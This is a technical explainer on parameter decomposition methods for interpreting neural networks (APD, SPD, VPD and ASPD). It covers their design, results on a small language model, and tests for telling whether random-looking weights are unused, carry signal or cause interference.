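The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a set of components, each as long as that list, to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each component should also be simple, with matrices that have low rank (few independent directions) and occupy few layers.

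To train the components, APD first uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output for a given input. It then keeps only the components with the largest estimates and adjusts them until they reproduce the original output on their own. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights for this fact may be spread over several layers, but they should form one component. Removing that component should affect the output only for inputs that use the fact.

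Components that span layers suit co-adapted matrices. One of the toy networks computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so it compresses its input features with W and reads them back with Wᵀ. APD found one component for each feature. Since W and Wᵀ share weights, each component contains both the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it. In another toy network, APD recovered functions whose weights were in more than one layer. A column of a random matrix and the matching part of its reader could therefore belong to the same component.

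The drawback is size, because 100 components of a network with 67 million weights would contain 6.7 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to training settings. Their successor method (SPD) cuts each matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each rank-one piece measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. In a 768-by-768 matrix, a piece has 1,536 numbers, while the whole matrix has 589,824. According to the announcement of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately than APD and, unlike APD, did not shrink the learned weights. But a rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group pieces afterwards to find a mechanism that spans several matrices.

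### Removing unneeded pieces in any combination

The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), appeared in May 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) used it to decompose all of a small language model except its embeddings. VPD adds a remainder to the pieces of each matrix W so that the total is always exactly W.

A separate network predicts each piece's causal importance, g, at every position in the text. If g is 1, the model needs the piece there. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the piece should leave the output unchanged. VPD multiplies each piece by

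m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can take any strength between absent and complete. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of r values.

This is much stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose a decomposition contains two large pieces that cancel, A and −A. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one disrupts the output. VPD therefore has to treat both as important, or find a decomposition without them.

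The strict condition also rules out a decomposition that merely memorizes the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input, with weights chosen to give the right output for that input, and treat all the other components as unneeded. Keeping only the component assigned to each input would reproduce every training output, although the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The decomposition would fail the strict condition because also keeping some of the supposedly unneeded components would change the output.

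Nobody can test every combination, so VPD draws some values of r at random, as SPD does, and finds others with an adversarial optimizer, which searches for the removals that change the output most. Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, reports in the paper's appendices that when it trained decompositions without this optimizer, some supposedly harmless removals gave worse-than-random results.

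Two penalties keep the description short. The first discourages high importance values, so few pieces should count as needed at any position. The second grows slightly faster than the share of positions at which a piece is needed. Over 1,000 positions, the second penalty is about 4.5 units for one piece needed at half of them, but about 4.0 in total for two pieces each needed at a quarter. This encourages VPD to split a piece that serves two unrelated purposes.

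VPD therefore defines its pieces within single matrices but tests them by their effect on the whole network's output. In the two-dimensional example, we can split the rotation R into two pieces, one for each input coordinate. Removing the first piece changes the output for (1, 0) from (3, 0) to (0, 0) if V fits R, but changes nothing if V is zero. This test can distinguish two networks with identical copies of R, which no test of R's weights alone can do.

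The same reasoning applies to the random rotations that QuaRot inserts into language models. Given a decomposition of one copy of a model, rotating the ends of the pieces along with the matrices produces an equally good decomposition of another copy. Removing any pieces from one copy has the same effect as removing the corresponding pieces from the other, although the corresponding pieces contain different numbers.

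VPD only partly answers the objection to judging components in isolation. Its removal test takes the rest of the network into account, but VPD still measures a component's simplicity within its own matrix, and the component's vectors u and v don't show which later components use it.

### Results in a small language model

The model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has four layers and about 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD had 38,912 rank-one pieces available for the model's 24 matrices, but only 9,972 had a mean importance above one in a million. On average, a position needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

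Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so their ranks add up to at most 18,432. The number of pieces in use is about half of this total, and the number needed at an average position is about 1% of it. In the second layer, the query matrix has only 15 pieces in use and the attention-output matrix has 97. If the decomposition is accurate, the model can do without most directions in these matrices.

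The next table shows how accurately the pieces predict text. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights kept | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
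| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance does little damage. It raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on average. Keeping a random fraction of each unneeded piece, about half on average, raises the loss by roughly half as much. The pieces that VPD labels unneeded therefore still contribute something together, so we shouldn't treat them all as inert.

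The decomposition does worse when the adversarial optimizer has more time to search. Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions on 128 passages of 512 tokens.

| Adversarial optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model therefore assigns high probability to wrong tokens, even though the optimizer can only remove weights that VPD classifies as unneeded.

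One possible explanation is that VPD missed pieces that the model needs, and another is interference. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each change an output by a tiny amount ε, up or down at random. The total change is usually around 100ε. An optimizer that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 5,000ε, which is 50 times as much. Goodfire therefore considers complete robustness too strict a requirement. During evaluation, it makes the optimizer use the same removals for every passage in a batch, so the optimizer can't exploit the noise in each passage separately.

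Applying the removals found on one batch to new text would help separate the two explanations. If the removals still broke the model, VPD would probably have missed something systematic. Removals tuned to interference should do much less damage on new text.

### A successful removal can be misleading

A model may have used a component even if it still works after that component is removed. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could predict "her", without using adversarial removals. They found a set of six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when they protected these six and chose adversarially which other components to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005.

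The six pieces carry information about the princess's gender and the verb "lost", but they do not suppress other computations that would predict different words. A search that did use adversarial removals kept 150 pieces. When those pieces were protected, "her" still had a probability of 0.443 under the worst removals. The smaller set looks simpler because it omits pieces that prevent errors in the full model.

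A similar problem arose when the model had to close an angle bracket. Removing a group of attention-output pieces from the full model reduced the probability of the correct prediction from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from a version that kept only the pieces chosen for that prediction left the probability at about 1. An investigator who tested only the reduced version would conclude that the group was irrelevant. The same could happen with a random matrix, so the effect of removing it should be tested in the original network, where the competing signals are present.

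The network that predicts importance can also make a removal look better than it should. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. It receives the model's activations and selects which pieces to keep, so its selection can encode part of the answer. Goodfire notes that training directly on the selected pieces would give almost perfect predictions without showing that the pieces capture the model's computation. Random and adversarial removals reduce this risk because the importance network only partly controls them.

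### Strong activation and causal importance

A piece can respond strongly to an input without affecting the output. Braun and colleagues therefore distinguish causal importance from local activation, which for a piece uvᵀ and an incoming vector h is

a = ‖u‖(v·h)

This formula measures only how strongly the piece responds. It says nothing about whether a later layer uses the result.

One query piece in the model's second layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to related verbs such as "seems". But it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", so it matters in "there is" but not in "she is". Two key pieces match this query piece, one responding mainly to "it" and the other mainly to "there". When neither key piece is active, the query piece has little effect on where the model attends, even if it is active itself.

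The same weights can be important in one sentence and irrelevant in the next, depending on which other components are active. A random matrix whose output no later layer uses would be an extreme case, with high local activation at every position but no causal importance.

Editing a component also requires knowing how later layers use its output. Braun and colleagues edited a component that responds to the start of an emoticon so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o". They kept the component's input direction, v, and replaced its output direction, u, with a direction from the unembedding matrix that raises the score of "o". The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. Low-rank adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Braun and colleagues suggest that the edit may have disturbed the one layer between the edited matrix and the output.

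### Predictions for an essential random matrix

Suppose a network depends on a full-rank random matrix R and uses all of its directions on nearly every input. It should be possible to describe R as a single component, because the network never uses one part without the others. VPD has to cut it into rank-one pieces first, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. For any perpendicular directions q₁, …, qₙ of length 1,

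R = (Rq₁)q₁ᵀ + … + (Rqₙ)qₙᵀ

If R is the rotation by 50 degrees, we can use the two input axes as q₁ and q₂. The pieces then write along (0.64, 0.77) and (−0.77, 0.64). If we first turn the axes by 30 degrees, the pieces write along (0.17, 0.98) and (−0.98, 0.17). Both pairs add up to R. If both input coordinates are usually active, the network needs both pieces of either pair, so neither pair reveals a more fundamental mechanism than the other.

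If inputs are so sparse that only one coordinate is active at a time, the first pair needs one piece per input and the second usually needs two, so VPD's penalty for using many pieces would favour the first pair. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, we expect VPD to find up to 10,000 pieces, each reading one feature and writing its random vector. These pieces would be meaningful, but the way they divide R would come from the features in the data, since R itself is random.

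For dense inputs, VPD's design leads to four predictions:

- **The remainder should not hide R.** VPD always gives the remainder an importance of zero, so the optimizer can remove it at any position. If R were there, removing it would break the network, and training would push R into the pieces. A cutoff based on the Marchenko-Pastur law has no such safeguard.
- **R should need many pieces everywhere.** A random matrix of width 768 could need close to 768 pieces at every position. The weakest directions might disappear, because they add little to the output and each extra piece incurs a penalty.
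- **The cuts should vary between runs.** Decompositions that start from different random values should agree on most of R, but not on the individual pieces.
- **Grouping should only partly restore R.** VPD groups pieces that tend to be important at the same positions. The pieces of R would always be important together, but so would any other pieces that the network always needs, including those of other matrices.

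No matrix in the small language model fits the second prediction. The last layer needs more pieces than any other, but an average of only 92 per matrix across its six matrices. Unless VPD missed much of what the model uses, none of the 24 matrices acts as a dense, full-rank channel.

Braun and colleagues also increased the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in the main run, and the number in use hardly changed. This is evidence that the number in use reflects the model, not just the method's capacity. But a stable number would not rule out arbitrary cuts in a dense random matrix, since every way of cutting such a matrix along perpendicular directions gives the same number of pieces.

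In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter asked whether the paper's method, VPD, depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens, and worried that the circuits most important for safety might be active much more often. Someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors replied that VPD can also find components that the model uses almost everywhere. For example, one query component and one key component, which direct attention to recent tokens, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively.

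But according to the reply, if one layer contained many circuits that were active at every position, VPD "would have trouble teasing those circuits apart". The reply's claim that separation is possible in theory also excludes circuits that are always active at the same times. Leaving an essential random matrix unseparated would be reasonable if all of its directions form one channel, but it would be a failure if several unrelated mechanisms happened to use the matrix constantly.

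The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas would be good for testing these predictions, because their interiors are known to be random and essential. Researchers could decompose the same interior several times with one set of embeddings, then again with embeddings trained for another task. Differences between runs with the same embeddings would show how arbitrary the decomposition is. Any further differences after changing the embeddings would show how much the components depend on the task.

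### Tying pieces to activations

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) note that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that its weights alone do not show which one the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), narrows the choice by tying the pieces to the model's activations. It learns a set of sparse activation features and assigns each one a rank-one piece, which the feature switches on or off.

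The main goals of training are for the features to reconstruct the model's activations and for the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix under study. The second goal provides a training signal at that matrix that doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. ASPD omits VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that they can be removed in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects.

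The comparison of methods used one matrix from each of three language models, with an average of 32 active pieces. A language model was given four examples that activated the same piece and one that did not belong, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model and matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP matrix of the first layer | 68% | 37% |
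| Gemma-2-2B, second MLP matrix of a middle layer | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention-output matrix of a middle layer | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also removed selected pieces from the weights to see whether the effect was confined to chosen features in the matrix's output. For single features in Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's removals were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, while VPD's were no better targeted than random ones.

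These results suggest that ASPD is easier to apply to large models, but they don't show that VPD's pieces are generally meaningless. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, on individual matrices. In the small language model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, VPD's pieces were about as coherent as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way.

ASPD's loss for reproducing a matrix's output depends on the matrix and its input, but not on what later layers do with the output, so it can't show whether a network uses a random matrix. If two networks had the same R and the same incoming activations, but only one used R's output, this loss would be the same for both. VPD could distinguish them because its test uses the network's final output.

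ASPD might find convincing pieces in a random matrix that nothing uses. If an input is a sum of a few meaningful features fᵢ, a random matrix R turns it into a sum of the vectors Rfᵢ. A piece could read fᵢ and write Rfᵢ. It would activate on coherent examples because fᵢ does, and removing it would mainly affect Rfᵢ in the output. Running ASPD on a random replacement for each trained matrix would show how much of ASPD's score comes from the activations alone.

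Some of Cao and colleagues' other experiments include the part of the network that reads a matrix's output. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small and studied how the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from an attention head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Because query and key weights work together, this result shows what the pair does, not just what one matrix outputs.

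### Leftover, channel and interference

A random-looking part of a matrix can be in any of three conditions:

- **Unused leftover:** random starting values that remain in the matrix but do not affect the output.
- **Working channel:** random values that carry a signal to layers that can use it.
- **Interference:** random overlap that affects later signals but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

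The same random numbers could be in any of these conditions, because the difference lies in the rest of the network. The study of a tiny language model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, judges interference one virtual weight at a time. It does not try to separate the model's weights into "real" weights and added noise.

Five tests can help distinguish the three conditions. The table lists predictions based on the preceding experiments and derivations, and is not a published procedure. Each column assumes that the random part is in only one condition. In the leftover and interference conditions, the useful signals travel through other weights.

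| Test | Unused leftover | Working channel | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the random part | No change | Large loss of performance | No change on average, or a slight improvement |
| Replace it with fresh random values | No change | Large loss, unless other paths carry the signal | About as many errors, but on different inputs |
| Restore the whole matrix's original random values | Same result as with fresh values | Much better than with fresh values | About the same average result as with fresh values |
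| Rotate its output, then match the rotation in the reader | No change at either step | Fails, then recovers completely | Errors move, then return to the original inputs |
| Use fresh values, then retrain the reader | Nothing to recover | Recovers if the new values carry enough information and training succeeds | Errors remain about as common, but on different inputs |

Removing a component is the most direct way to tell whether it is a working channel, but removal cannot show whether the component's particular random values matter. Testing that requires comparing the original values with fresh random ones, as in the MNIST networks.

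If both do equally badly, as in Pythia-1B, the comparison doesn't settle the question. A more direct test would replace only the random part and keep the learned changes.

The rotation test distinguishes a mismatch from lost information. If the network fails after the first step and recovers after the second, the signal was always present but the reader could not use it. If a ReLU follows the random matrix, researchers can shuffle the ReLU units instead of rotating the matrix's output.

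Average performance often cannot distinguish unused leftovers from interference, because interference may help on some inputs and hurt on others. Researchers should therefore compare outputs input by input. They can also remove several parts at once, because removing any combination of leftovers should be harmless, while the effects of removing a carefully chosen combination of interfering parts can add up to a large error. VPD's adversarial optimizer may have found such a combination.

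A matrix can carry information and cause interference at the same time. In the network with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the same columns of R produce both the signals and the interference, so deleting a column to remove its interference would also remove a feature.

Replacing R and its reader together leaves this network able to detect the features as reliably as before, but its false alarms occur on different inputs. Rotating R and adjusting its reader to match instead leaves every score unchanged, so the false alarms occur on the same inputs.
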